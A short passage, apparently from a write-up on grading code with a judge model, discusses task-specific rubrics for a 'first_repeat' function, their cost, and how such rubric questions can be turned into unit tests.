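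For `first_repeat`, a specific rubric could ask whether the function returns the value whose second appearance comes earliest, whether it returns None for an empty list, and whether it is fast enough for the longest list the request allows. The second question directs the judge to the empty list, on which answer C crashes. FrontierCode's maintainers write criteria like these for patches to their own projects, but we can't infer from student exercises how much such criteria improve a judge's grades on a large project.

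Writing a rubric for every task takes time, and a rubric based on the steps of known solutions can penalise a good method that its author didn't think of. Questions about what the code must do avoid this problem, and the evaluator can turn many of them into unit tests.
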